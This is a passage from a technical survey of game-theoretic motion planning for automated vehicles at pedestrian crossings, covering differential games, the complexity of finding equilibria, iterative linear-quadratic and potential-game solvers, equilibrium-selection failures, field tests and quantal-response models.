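x is the joint state, u_i is what player i controls, and x′ is the rate at which the state changes. At a crossing, x could list the vehicle's position, heading and speed and the pedestrian's position and velocity, and the vehicle's controls could be its acceleration and how fast it turns. The function f describes the physics. For example, if the vehicle brakes at 2 m/s², f specifies that its speed falls by 2 metres per second every second.

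Each player also has a running cost g_i, which might penalise lateness, hard braking and coming close to others. The player tries to minimise the total over a period of T seconds:

J_i = ∫₀ᵀ g_i(t, x(t), u₁(t), …, u_N(t)) dt

A feedback strategy is now a function that gives a control for every time and state, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of such functions, one per player.

### Backward induction without turns

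Let V_i(t, x) be the cost that player i still expects from state x at time t if everyone plays the equilibrium. During a very short time dt, the player incurs a cost of g_i dt and the state moves to x + f dt. So

V_i(t, x) = min over u_i of [g_i dt + V_i(t + dt, x + f dt)]

This is the same step as in Sequential Chicken, with an extremely short turn. As dt shrinks to zero, it becomes a *Hamilton-Jacobi equation*:

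−∂V_i/∂t = min over u_i of [g_i + ∇V_i · f]

The gradient ∇V_i measures how quickly the expected cost V_i changes with each number in the state. A solver starts at time T, when no cost remains, and works backwards. The feedback strategy is the control that achieves the minimum in each state.

There is one equation per player, and they have to be solved together because f contains everyone's controls. Bressan and Priuli, in *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, study a very small case. Two players push a single number x up or down, so x′ = u₁ + u₂. Player i's running cost is h_i(x) + u_i²/2, and future costs count for less than present ones. Player i's best push is then minus the slope of V_i, and the first player's equation becomes

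V₁ = h₁ − V₁′V₂′ − (V₁′)²/2

The second player's equation has the same form. Each contains the slope of the other player's value, so neither can be solved alone.

Bressan and Priuli find that even this game can have infinitely many solutions when the players want exactly opposite things, although it has a unique one when both want x to move in the same direction. If x is the vehicle's lead, a pedestrian and a vehicle competing to go first are closer to the opposed case, although both also want to avoid a crash. As of 2005, Bressan and Priuli knew of no general theorem on whether such systems have solutions or how many. They also cite earlier work showing that for many games with a fixed end, typically when the state has several dimensions, the equations are *ill-posed*, meaning that a tiny change in the inputs can change the answer completely.

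The theory is much better when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, because a single equation then covers both. A designer could use it by treating the pedestrian as an opponent trying to get hit. But Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2023) point out in *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints* that this can be far too conservative, since most people are not adversaries. The vehicle would tend to freeze again. They also note that when players don't know each other's cost functions, whether the general game has a solution is an open question.

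### Why a grid is too slow

The standard numerical method stores V_i at the points of a grid and estimates its slopes from the values at neighbouring points. With m points per dimension and n dimensions, the grid has mⁿ points, and the solver updates all of them at every time step. Computing time and memory therefore grow exponentially with n, as the number of states does in a discrete game.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulate an intersection with two cars and a pedestrian, whose combined state has 14 dimensions. A grid with 20 points per dimension would have 1.6×10¹⁸ points, and halving the spacing would multiply that by about 16,000.

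Zhang and colleagues use neural networks instead of a grid. They train the networks to satisfy the equations at randomly chosen states, and test them on games with 5, 9 and 13 dimensions. This avoids the exponential growth in memory, but it works well only if the value changes smoothly, which collisions prevent.

### Two safe speeds with a crash between them

Suppose a vehicle is 30 metres from the conflict point and has a target speed of 10 m/s. A pedestrian will occupy the conflict point from second 2 to second 5. At a constant speed v, the vehicle arrives after 30/v seconds, so it is safe above 15 m/s or below 6 m/s. Each speed has a penalty equal to the square of its difference from 10, plus a very large amount if there is a crash.

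| Speed | Arrival | Result | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m/s | 6 s | passes after her | 25 |
| 6 m/s | 5 s | arrives as she leaves | 16 |
| 10 m/s | 3 s | crash | crash penalty |
| 15 m/s | 2 s | gets there just before her | 25 |
| 20 m/s | 1.5 s | passes before her | 100 |

The cost has two separate low points, at 6 and 15 m/s, and the vehicle's preferred speed lies between them. A program that starts at 20 m/s and improves the speed in small steps will stop at 15, a local solution that no small change improves. The cost is lower at 6, but reaching it in small steps means passing through speeds that cause a crash.

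In this example, a 50 km/h speed limit would rule out the faster option, since 15 m/s is 54 km/h. But the same problem occurs with steering. A vehicle might be able to pass a pedestrian on either side, while following the average of those two paths would hit her.

Collisions also make the value function jump. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 metres to stop. If it can't steer around a pedestrian standing in its path, it can avoid her from 21 metres away but not from 19. Zhang and colleagues treat collisions as forbidden, so any state in which a collision is unavoidable has infinite cost. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation uses the slope of the value function, which doesn't exist at the boundary between these states and the safe ones.

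Their toy example shows why this misleads a neural network. The function, defined on the interval from −1 to 1, is −1 to the left of zero and 0 to the right, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. A network that outputs 0 everywhere also has zero slope, and it has the right value at the right-hand end. Random test points will almost never land exactly on the jump, so the measured training error is zero even though the network is wrong on the left half of the interval.

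Their best remedy was to add solved examples from both sides of such jumps. They also found that a small average error in the value did not ensure safe driving. Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to a whole range of player types in *Parametric Value Approximation for General-sum Differential Games with State Constraints*, but report that standard networks still have trouble converging where collision constraints make the value very steep.

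Replacing the infinite cost with a large, smooth penalty removes the jump, but the hump between the two low points remains.

### What concave payoffs would guarantee

A payoff is *concave* in a player's own action if, for any two actions, every action in between gives a payoff at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of the two payoffs. A concave payoff therefore can't have two peaks with a valley between them. A game has a pure Nash equilibrium if every player's payoff is continuous and concave in their own action, and the available actions form a bounded range that includes its endpoints.

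The reason is easiest to see when each player chooses one number. Concavity means that a player's best replies form one unbroken range, which doesn't jump as the other player's action gradually changes. If both players' best replies are plotted on the same graph, the two curves therefore have to cross somewhere, and that crossing is an equilibrium.

The vehicle's payoff in the example is not concave, because 5 and 16 m/s are both safe but their average, 10.5 m/s, causes a crash. The vehicle's best reply also jumps. Suppose the pedestrian still occupies the conflict point for 3 seconds but chooses when to step in. If she steps in just before 2.12 seconds, the vehicle does best to slow to about 5.9 m/s and pass after her. If she steps in just after that, it does best to speed up to about 14.1 m/s and pass first. Because of this jump, the two best-reply curves may not cross.

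Most crossings probably still have an equilibrium, since "the vehicle goes first" and "the pedestrian goes first" are usually both stable. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek, 2026) gives a simple game that has none. The two players pick numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. The first player's payoff is (x₁ − x₂)², and the second player's is the negative of that. The game could describe a vehicle choosing where to pass on a wide road and a person trying to block it. Wherever the vehicle goes, the blocker moves closer, and once the blocker is directly in front, the vehicle gains by moving to the side. The game doesn't even have a local equilibrium, because at any pair of positions one player can gain from an arbitrarily small move.

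This game does have a mixed equilibrium. The blocker stands in the middle, and the vehicle picks either edge of the road with equal probability. Kosohorská and colleagues note that every game with continuous payoffs on bounded, closed ranges has a mixed equilibrium. But that equilibrium may require spreading probability over infinitely many actions.

Suppose a pedestrian and a vehicle have both stopped, and each decides how long to wait for the other to give in. Going first is worth 2 seconds of waiting. Waiting an instant longer uses up that time and helps only if the other player gives in during it. A player is therefore indifferent between waiting and giving in if the other gives in at a constant rate of one-half per second. In the mixed equilibrium, the time each player is prepared to wait is random, averages 2 seconds, and can take any value from zero upwards. A player who gave in only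 at whole seconds would be easy to exploit, because the other would never give in just before a whole second.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

A finite game always has an equilibrium, so the computational question is how long it takes to find one. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time is *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

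The relevant class of problems is PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument in a directed graph". Its central problem, End-of-a-Line, can be pictured as a search through a building. Each room has at most one door in and one door out, and a short program calculates where the doors lead. The search starts in a room with a door out but no door in, and the task is to find another room with only one door. One must exist because the path from the first room can't loop back on itself and has to end somewhere. But if the rooms are numbered with 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ of them, and the path may go through a large share. PPAD contains every search problem that a fast algorithm can convert into End-of-a-Line.

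Finding a Nash equilibrium is such a problem. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proved that the conversion also works in the other direction, so that any End-of-a-Line puzzle can be turned into a payoff table, even one for two players, whose equilibria give the answer. Finding an equilibrium of a finite two-player game is therefore *PPAD-complete*, or as hard as anything in the class. Nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack a fast algorithm, but nobody has found one in decades of searching.

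Concavity ensures that an equilibrium exists but doesn't make it easy to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022) show that finding an approximate equilibrium of a general concave game is in PPAD. They also show that the problem is PPAD-hard (at least as hard as everything in PPAD) even for multiplayer games in which each action is a set of numbers between fixed limits and the payoffs are low-degree polynomials and strongly concave, so that every player has exactly one best reply.

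Without concavity, many versions of the problem are *NP-hard*, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) compare several kinds of equilibrium. The last column covers both finding an equilibrium and checking whether one exists.

| Kind of equilibrium | Always exists? | Difficulty in general |
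| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure Nash | no | NP-hard |
| Mixed Nash | yes | NP-hard |
| Strict local (stable against small changes) | no | NP-hard |
| Second-order local (passes tests of slope and curvature) | no | NP-hard |
| First-order local (passes a test of slope only) | yes | PPAD-hard |

The first-order version always exists when payoffs are smooth, but it can be a poor guide to driving. It requires only that no player's payoff has a positive slope in any direction they can change their action. In the blocking game, every position in which the vehicle heads straight for the blocker meets this requirement, because the slope of the vehicle's payoff is zero there even though the payoff is the lowest possible.

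Cai and colleagues prove that some of these local problems are NP-hard even for a single player with many numbers to choose, so part of the difficulty doesn't come from having other players. They also find fast algorithms for some weaker kinds of equilibrium, in which the players' random choices are correlated. To act on such a solution in a single encounter, the players would need a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and an unsignalised crossing doesn't have one.

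These worst-case results show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm is fast on every game in a class as the games get larger, but they don't prove that any particular crossing is hard to solve. If the pedestrian and the vehicle each choose one constant speed, a program can try 200 values for each and check all 40,000 pairs almost instantly. A method designed for crossings can also take advantage of what crossings have in common.

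### Would an approximate equilibrium do?

In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some fixed ε, even finding an approximate equilibrium takes longer than polynomial time in two-player games with n actions per player. It takes roughly n to the power of log n, which matches the best known algorithm.

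Rubinstein's result assumes that End-of-a-Line takes nearly exponential time. In October 2026, algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a similar assumption about the logic problem 3-SAT, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) shows that many lower bounds based on that hypothesis survive almost unchanged under an older and weaker assumption. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) explains that the refutation doesn't directly contradict the assumption about End-of-a-Line, because the new algorithms shrink the exponent only by a slowly growing factor, and that assumption already allows for savings of this size. Rubinstein's lower bound therefore still stands, though the assumption behind it remains unproven.

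Fast algorithms exist for cruder approximations. According to Deng and colleagues, the best one for two players reaches an ε of about 0.31. In the original Chicken table, where payoffs run from −100 to 0 seconds, this means each player could miss out on up to 31 seconds. Every outcome except the crash would then count as an approximate equilibrium, including both players slowing down, since each could gain only 3 seconds by going. With a more realistic crash cost, even a much smaller ε would not determine who should yield.

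### Several equilibria and no agreed choice

Even with a perfect solver, the vehicle would have to choose between equilibria. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) notes that different equilibria can correspond to different passing orders, and that which one a solver reaches depends on its settings and its *warm start*, or initial guess. This is acceptable in a simulator, where one program moves everybody, but on a street the pedestrian doesn't know the vehicle's initial guess and may expect a different passing order.

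*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) tested robots that followed different equilibria of the same game, and they collided in most cases. Letting each robot re-solve the game at every step didn't fix this, because each kept following its own equilibrium. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) gives a similar example from a chase, where the pursuer expects the evader to turn right at a boundary but the evader plans to turn left. One partial remedy is to run the solver several times and keep more than one equilibrium as a possible prediction.

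The opposite failure is a standoff. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), two simulated vehicles in identical positions avoided a crash, but both yielded and neither took the right of way. Giving them different starting speeds was enough to settle which went first. Making one vehicle the leader also worked, provided both vehicles treated the same one as leader. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) links the problem of choosing an equilibrium to news reports of automated vehicles that got stuck facing each other in tight spaces.

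Choosing the equilibrium that is best for the vehicle can also be dangerous. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a father and daughter waiting to cross as an automated vehicle approaches. The vehicle does best in the equilibrium where it maintains its speed and they wait. But if they cross, the payoffs are −50 for the vehicle and −100 for the family, and even a low probability of this makes maintaining speed unattractive. Slowing down while they wait would lower the vehicle's payoff only slightly and protect both sides. But it isn't an equilibrium, because if the family is certain to wait, the vehicle does better by maintaining its speed.

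### When each player's options depend on the other

Many planners forbid collisions instead of penalising them. The speeds available to the vehicle then depend on what the pedestrian does, and the pedestrian's options depend on what the vehicle does. In the ordinary definition of a Nash equilibrium, each player's options are fixed. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that this is rarely true in traffic and uses a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no player can improve their own outcome while respecting the shared constraints.

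Shared constraints can greatly increase the number of equilibria. Suppose the vehicle 30 metres away and the pedestrian would both like to reach the conflict point after 3 seconds, but must arrive at least 1 second apart. Each player's cost is the square of the difference between their arrival time and their preferred time. If the vehicle goes first, it can arrive at any time a between 2 and 3 seconds, with the pedestrian arriving at a + 1. Every such pair is an equilibrium. The vehicle would like to arrive later and the pedestrian earlier, but neither can do so without violating the 1-second gap, and neither would gain by changing the order. The same is true if the pedestrian goes first.

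When speed is continuous, a pedestrian and a vehicle can agree on who goes first and still arrive at the same time. Suppose the vehicle's software picks the equilibrium in which the vehicle keeps its speed and the pedestrian slows down to arrive at 4 seconds. The pedestrian expects the one in which the vehicle speeds up to arrive at 2 seconds, so she keeps her pace. Both expect the vehicle to go first, but both arrive at 3 seconds.

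A planner can avoid this ambiguity by adding a rule for dividing the delay, but the rule works only if the pedestrian follows it too. The constraint also exists only in the planner's mathematics, so she can still choose an arrival time that the software has classified as impossible.

### A fraction of a second to decide

The vehicle has to do all this while moving. At 10 metres per second, it travels 2.5 metres in a quarter of a second, and a pedestrian can take half a step or stop in that time. Most planners therefore use a *receding horizon*, which means they plan several seconds ahead, carry out the beginning of the plan, and plan again from the new state.

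Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report that an earlier method took several minutes to solve one two-player game. Their own approximate solver took less than a quarter of a second to solve the 14-dimensional intersection problem from scratch, and less than 50 milliseconds per update in a test with real robots. Networks trained in advance, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, can supply a control 500 times a second, but the slow computation must be done before the drive, for games that resemble the ones the vehicle will meet.

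A low average solving time isn't enough for safety, because the difficult cases may be the ones where the vehicle most needs an answer. The method developed by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues has no proven limit on how many rounds of calculation it needs, and it isn't guaranteed to converge from every starting guess. A vehicle that relies on such a solver needs a safe fallback for when time runs out, such as braking or continuing with a plan it has already checked.

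## Fast solvers that settle for a local solution

Because continuous games are hard to solve completely, practical solvers start from a guess and improve it by searching only nearby strategies. At best, they usually find a local equilibrium, where no player can gain by slightly changing their own strategy.

Much of the recent work builds on the iterative linear-quadratic method, which Fridovich-Keil and colleagues first posted in 2019. It replaces the real game with a simpler one that a computer can solve exactly, then repeatedly corrects the simplification.

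### Approximate, solve, take a small step

A game is *linear-quadratic* if the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the players' controls, and each player's cost contains nothing more complicated than squares and products of these quantities. Driving isn't like this. A car's sideways speed, for example, depends on the sine of its heading. But over a short enough stretch, any smooth curve is close to a straight line or a parabola, so the method works as follows:

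1. Guess a strategy for every player, and simulate what happens if they all follow it.
2. Around the resulting paths, replace the equations of motion with linear ones and each player's cost with a quadratic one.
3. Solve this simplified game exactly.
4. Move every player's strategy a small way towards the solution.
5. Simulate again, and repeat until the paths stop changing.

The steps have to be small because the approximation is accurate only near the current paths. For a car driving straight ahead at 10 metres per second, turning by 30 degrees in the linear approximation gives it a sideways speed of 5.2 metres per second and leaves its forward speed at 10, while the correct speeds are 5 and 8.7. For a turn of 3 degrees, the errors are negligible. When Fridovich-Keil and colleagues moved all the way to the solution in each round, the calculation often diverged, but with a small fixed step,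 such as 1% of the way, it usually converged.

For many vehicles, a change of variables removes part of this problem. *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin, 2019) describes a vehicle by its velocity in two fixed directions instead of by its speed and heading. The vehicle's motion is then exactly linear, and only the costs need approximating. In three simulated traffic scenarios, this version converged more often and more quickly than the original. However, converting the answer back into steering means dividing by the speed, which is impossible when the vehicle is standing still. The method therefore adds costs that keep the players away from such states. This restriction is awkward at a crossing, where yielding often means stopping.

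### Solving the simplified game

Step 3 is backward induction again, and one turn of it fits in a few lines. Suppose a pedestrian and a vehicle are due at the conflict point too close together, and the gap between their arrival times is x seconds shorter than they would like. The vehicle can widen the gap by u seconds and the pedestrian by w seconds, which leaves a shortfall of x − u − w. Each player's cost is the square of their own adjustment plus a multiple of the square of the remaining shortfall. The multiple is 1 for the vehicle and 3 for the pedestrian, who has more to fear:

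- vehicle: u² + (x − u − w)²
- pedestrian: w² + 3(x − u − w)²

Each player's cost is lowest where its slope is zero. For the vehicle, this means u equals the remaining shortfall, and for the pedestrian, w equals three times the remaining shortfall. The pedestrian cares more about the gap, so it makes up three fifths of the original shortfall, while the vehicle makes up one fifth and one fifth remains.

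At this solution the vehicle's cost is 0.08x² and the pedestrian's is 0.48x². Both are again multiples of x², so the turn before has the same form, with new multiples in place of 1 and 3. The equations that calculate each turn's multiples from those of the turn after it are called *coupled Riccati equations*. They are coupled because each player's new multiple depends on both players' adjustments.

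In a full traffic game, the multiples become tables of numbers, and the solver works out all the players' adjustments together from one set of linear equations per time step. The result is a feedback strategy for each player:

control = current plan − P × (departure from the expected state) − α

P gives the player's reaction when someone strays from the expected path, and α corrects the plan. The method's small step applies to α.

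For N players and an n-dimensional state, the computation per time step grows in proportion to N³n³. Doubling the number of road users doubles both N and n, so the computation grows 64-fold. This is a steep increase, but still smaller than on a grid, where doubling n squares the number of points.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tried the method on the simulated intersection with two cars and a pedestrian. In the solution, one car speeds up to pass in front of the other and then slows to let the pedestrian cross, and both cars steer slightly away from her. They also tried the method on a small wheeled robot crossing a room while two people walked through it. The robot planned 10 seconds ahead and updated its plan every quarter of a second. In the run they describe, one person turned sharply and unexpectedly, and the robot changed its path to keep its distance. They call this a proof of concept,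 and point out that the method assumes everyone wants to avoid a collision, which may make the robot less cautious than it would be with a conventional planner.

### The starting guess can decide who goes first

Suppose a pedestrian and a vehicle would both like to reach the conflict point after 3 seconds. If their arrival times a and b are less than a second apart, both incur a penalty:

- vehicle: (a − 3)² + 2(1 − |a − b|)²
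- pedestrian: (b − 3)² + 2(1 − |a − b|)²

If the starting guess puts the vehicle ahead, even by a hundredth of a second, the solver moves it further ahead and settles at 2.6 seconds for the vehicle and 3.4 for the pedestrian. If the guess puts the pedestrian ahead, the solver settles at the same times swapped. Both answers are equilibria, and the solver can't move from one to the other in small steps because the penalty is highest between them.

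Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured this effect in a game where three simulated people swap places in a corridor about 1.5 metres wide while trying to stay at least a metre apart. They ran the solver from 500 random starting strategies. Nearly all the runs ended in one of three patterns, which differed in who made way for whom. Six runs did not converge and had to be replaced. Another five converged to other paths, on which people came within half a metre of each other. A vehicle therefore has to check a plan for safety even when the solver converges.

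The usual starting guess has every vehicle driving to its destination as if the others weren't there, as in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026). Whichever vehicle would reach the conflict point first is then ahead in the guess, and the solver tends to keep that order. This is sensible, but a pedestrian at a marked crossing may expect the car to stop for her even when it would arrive first.

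### Converging without reaching an equilibrium

A solver that plans for a single driver can check whether each step lowers the driver's cost. In a game, one player's cost may have to rise when another's falls, so no single number measures progress. This is one reason Fridovich-Keil and colleagues can't guarantee that their method converges.

Even when it does, the answer may not be a local equilibrium of the real problem. The final strategies are an equilibrium of the last approximation, and with several players that approximation leaves out some of the ways one player's cost depends on another's controls. With a single driver, the final strategy would also be a local optimum of the real problem.

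One can test the answer afterwards by fixing what everyone else does and looking for a better plan for one player, as Khakpour and colleagues did for simulated drivers. When the solver had converged, 93% to 94% of the drivers could not reduce their own cost by more than 1%. Including the cases where it hadn't converged, the figure was 86% to 89%. Most answers were therefore close to equilibrium, but the test checks only for an open-loop equilibrium because it fixes the other drivers' movements, not their rules for reacting.

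### When one optimisation is enough

Some games have a function, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost whenever that player alone changes strategy. At the potential's lowest point, no player can lower their cost by changing strategy alone, so that point is a Nash equilibrium. The solver can therefore treat the whole game as one optimisation problem.

Kavuncu, Yaraneri and Mehr (2021), in *Potential iLQR*, prove that a traffic game has a potential if each player's motion depends only on their own controls and any two players attach the same cost to being close to each other. The potential is the sum of everybody's private costs, with the collision cost of each pair counted once. In the example with arrival times, it is

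(a − 3)² + (b − 3)² + 2(1 − |a − b|)²

This structure rules out cases like the blocking game, where no pure equilibrium exists. It also reduces the computation per time step from N³n³ to n³. In 1,000 simulated encounters between three road users at an intersection, the method was about six times as fast as the iterative linear-quadratic one. However, the strategies are open-loop, so the vehicle can respond to surprises only by replanning. The method also improves a guess in small steps, and the example has two minima, one for each order of passing.

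The assumption of equal collision costs is doubtful for a pedestrian and a car, and Kavuncu and colleagues leave unequal costs to future work. A two-player game doesn't need the assumption if one player's collision cost is a fixed multiple of the other's, because dividing all of a player's costs by the same number doesn't change their best choice. If a collision is ten times as bad for the pedestrian, dividing her costs by ten makes the two collision costs equal and gives the game a potential. But her delay then counts for only a tenth as much, so if one of them has to lose 2 seconds, the potential is lowest when she waits. That outcome is an equilibrium, but a designer who chose it because it minimises the potential would be favouring the car, even though a collision is worse for the pedestrian.

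*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a potential to control one-tenth-scale cars. Its controller chooses from a short list of accelerations, each held for 1.5 seconds, so it can try every pair and doesn't need a starting guess. This is the controller that left two identically placed cars waiting for each other. When the other car approached quickly and then braked, the car that had yielded also failed to start again.

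The same study tested leader-follower controllers. When both cars were programmed as leaders, they collided. The paper reports that in its simulation, by contrast, one of the two leaders yielded safely. But the centres of the simulated cars came within 2.3 centimetres of each other, far less than the length of either car, so unless that figure is a mistake, they collided in the simulation too.

### Searching with a swarm

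The solver in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) forbids collisions with a constraint that both players share. For any pair of plans, it adds up how much each player could gain by switching to another permitted plan. This total is zero at a generalised Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so the solver looks for the pair with the lowest total. It searches without following slopes, using a *particle swarm*, a set of candidate pairs that move at random while being drawn towards the best pair that each has found and the best that any has found.

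A swarm can compare plans that are far apart, so it can get from "the vehicle passes first" to "the vehicle passes second" without going through intermediate plans that end in a crash. But it checks only a random sample of alternatives, so a total of zero means only that the sample contained no better plan. The total is also zero at every equilibrium, so it can't be used to choose between them.

The researchers installed the solver in a Renault Zoé and tested it on a track near Versailles. The Zoé and a car with a human driver approached a crossroads without signals from opposite sides, and each turned left across the other's path. In one scenario, the Zoé slowed to about 2 metres per second and crossed after the other car had cleared the junction. In the second, the Zoé crossed first, while the other car was still some way off. These runs show that the solver works in a real car near a human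 driver, but the conflicts were mild. A rule that lets whichever car arrives first go first would presumably have led to the same order.

### Spreading the work over several control steps

A vehicle that plans several times a second faces nearly the same game each time. In *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, Liu and Liu (2026) use this similarity to avoid solving any game completely. Their solver takes the plan from the previous control step, shifts it forward in time, and improves it two or three times before the vehicle acts on it.

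Each improvement uses Newton's method, which approximates the slope of the cost by a straight line and moves to the point where that line reaches zero. A faster but less accurate version calculates the slope's rate of change only once per control step and reuses the result.

Liu and Liu simulated five vehicles crossing an intersection, replanning every 0.24 seconds, and compared the plans with those of a much slower solver that searches more widely. The errors were small while the vehicles were far apart and largest when they met in the middle, because the game changed quickly from one step to the next there. A pedestrian who suddenly stops or steps off the kerb could change the game more abruptly than any of these vehicles did.

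Reusing the old plan also tends to preserve the order of passing. This keeps the vehicle from switching between going first and yielding, but it can commit the vehicle to an order that the pedestrian hasn't accepted.

### A game fitted to real drivers

Khakpour and colleagues use the iterative linear-quadratic method to simulate human drivers, and they compare their results with recorded traffic more thoroughly than any of the other studies here. They estimated ten parameters for each driver, such as preferred speed and reaction delay, from recordings of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. They then predicted how another 96 vehicles would move, using only their starting states and routes.

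Over about 8 seconds, the predicted positions were off by 7.4 metres on average. The error was 11.7 metres for SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, and 7.8 metres for a version of the model in which each driver plans around a fixed forecast of the others. About 90% of the squared error was in timing rather than in the path, and part of the timing error arose because the recordings didn't include the traffic lights.

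A further test on the 819 vehicles measured how much the game itself contributed. The gain was small but, as the theory predicts, larger for drivers with another vehicle nearby. For them, the game reduced the error by 0.47 metres compared with fixed forecasts, from about 8.1 metres to 7.6. For drivers with no other vehicle nearby, it made a difference of only 0.07 metres.

The researchers could not estimate from the recordings how strongly drivers try to avoid a conflict, because the vehicles rarely came close enough for this to matter. They therefore simulated 93 tighter conflicts, in which the two vehicles would have arrived within 2 seconds of each other. With a typical weight on avoiding conflicts, 43% ended in a collision, because the penalty for contact was finite and, near the point of contact, colliding was penalized less than braking. Making the weight ten times larger reduced collisions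 to 12%. Adding a much stiffer penalty for contact eliminated them, although the solver then ran out of rounds more often. The researchers set the values that prevented crashes by hand and used the data only for the drivers' style.

### Run times, and who took part

| Source | Road users in the test | Time per solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fridovich-Keil and colleagues | Two cars and a pedestrian, all simulated | under 250 ms |
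| Fridovich-Keil and colleagues | A small robot and two people on foot | under 50 ms |
| Kavuncu and colleagues | Three simulated vehicles | 14 ms on average |
| *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* | An automated car and a human-driven car | 20 to 49 ms on average |
| *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* | Two one-tenth-scale cars | 0.8 ms at most |
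| Khakpour and colleagues | Simulated cars, based on recorded drivers | 2.1 s (median) |

These times come from different computers and very different games, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For example, the scale cars plan only 1.5 seconds ahead, which is less time than a pedestrian needs to cross a lane. The 2.1 seconds in the last row is fast enough for a traffic simulator, because it covers a longer stretch of driving, but too slow for a vehicle that has to plan four times a second. The solve time also rises quickly with the number of vehicles, from 0.4 seconds for one to 10.4 seconds for four. Even with 100 rounds allowed, the solver converged for only 79 of the 96 vehicles.

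Only one of these tests included people on foot, and it used a small robot indoors. The full-size car and the scale models were tested only with other vehicles.

### Cautious, aggressive and grouped pedestrians

The most detailed application to pedestrians is Rafee Musabbir's 2023 dissertation at the University of California, Davis, *Autonomous Vehicle Interaction with Pedestrians in Urban Environment*. It simulates a vehicle approaching a crosswalk at 2 to 3.5 metres per second (7 to 13 km/h) while people cross from both sides. The solver is a version of the iterative linear-quadratic method that includes random noise in the players' controls, because the vehicle and the pedestrians can't predict each other's movements exactly.

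Cautious pedestrians in this model want more space and incur a larger penalty for losing it. They start slowly and speed up once the vehicle has passed. Aggressive pedestrians accept 0.75 metres instead of 1 metre and incur a smaller penalty for coming closer. They speed up and cross first, and the vehicle adjusts its speed to let them. A group of four aggressive pedestrians also crosses first, while the vehicle slows down and steers past them.

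In another scenario, two pedestrians start at equal distances on opposite sides, one walking at 1.2 metres per second and the other at 1.3. The faster one crosses ahead of the vehicle and the slower one waits until it has passed. Rafee Musabbir presents this as the dilemma of a pedestrian who can't decide whether to hurry or wait. It also shows how sensitive the outcome is to the starting conditions, a limitation he acknowledges. A real vehicle can't measure a pedestrian's speed perfectly, and an error of 0.1 metres per second might make it predict the wrong crossing order.

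These simulations show that one solver can produce a range of plausible behaviour, but not that a vehicle could recognise that behaviour on a street. The solver is given each pedestrian's costs in advance, whereas a vehicle would have to work out from a few steps whether someone is cautious or aggressive.

Rafee Musabbir also compared the simulations with 44 samples of real crossings at two sites in Davis, where observers with stopwatches timed people crossing in front of ordinary cars. The observed averages ranged from 10.3 seconds for one pedestrian to 11.0 for a group of five, and the simulated averages were within about a third of a second of them. This is weaker support than it looks, because crossing time depends mostly on the distance and walking speeds, which are inputs to the model. For groups, he also multiplied the simulated times by a factor taken from the same field data, such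 as 1.04 for four people. A more direct test of the game would have compared how often the pedestrian went first in the simulation and on the street.

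## Players who make errors and reason only a few steps

All of these solvers assume that players make no errors, but people at a kerb misjudge, hesitate and guess. Several models keep the payoff table but replace the perfectly rational player with one who can make errors.

### Errors that depend on what they cost

With quantal response, players choose better actions more often, but not always. In the logit form that Dang and colleagues use, a player who expects payoff Q(a) from action a chooses it with probability

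P(a) = e^(λQ(a)) / Σ e^(λQ(b))

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the player chooses the best action more reliably. With payoffs in seconds, a player picks an action that is 3 seconds better 95% of the time at λ = 1, and 57% of the time at λ = 0.1.

In a quantal response equilibrium, both players respond this way and each correctly anticipates how often the other errs. In the original Chicken table, if the other player goes fast with probability p, going fast is worth −100p and slowing down p − 3. When both players behave alike,

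p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(3 − 101p)))

| λ | Chance that each goes fast | Chance that both do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no limit (Nash) | 3% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 3% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% |

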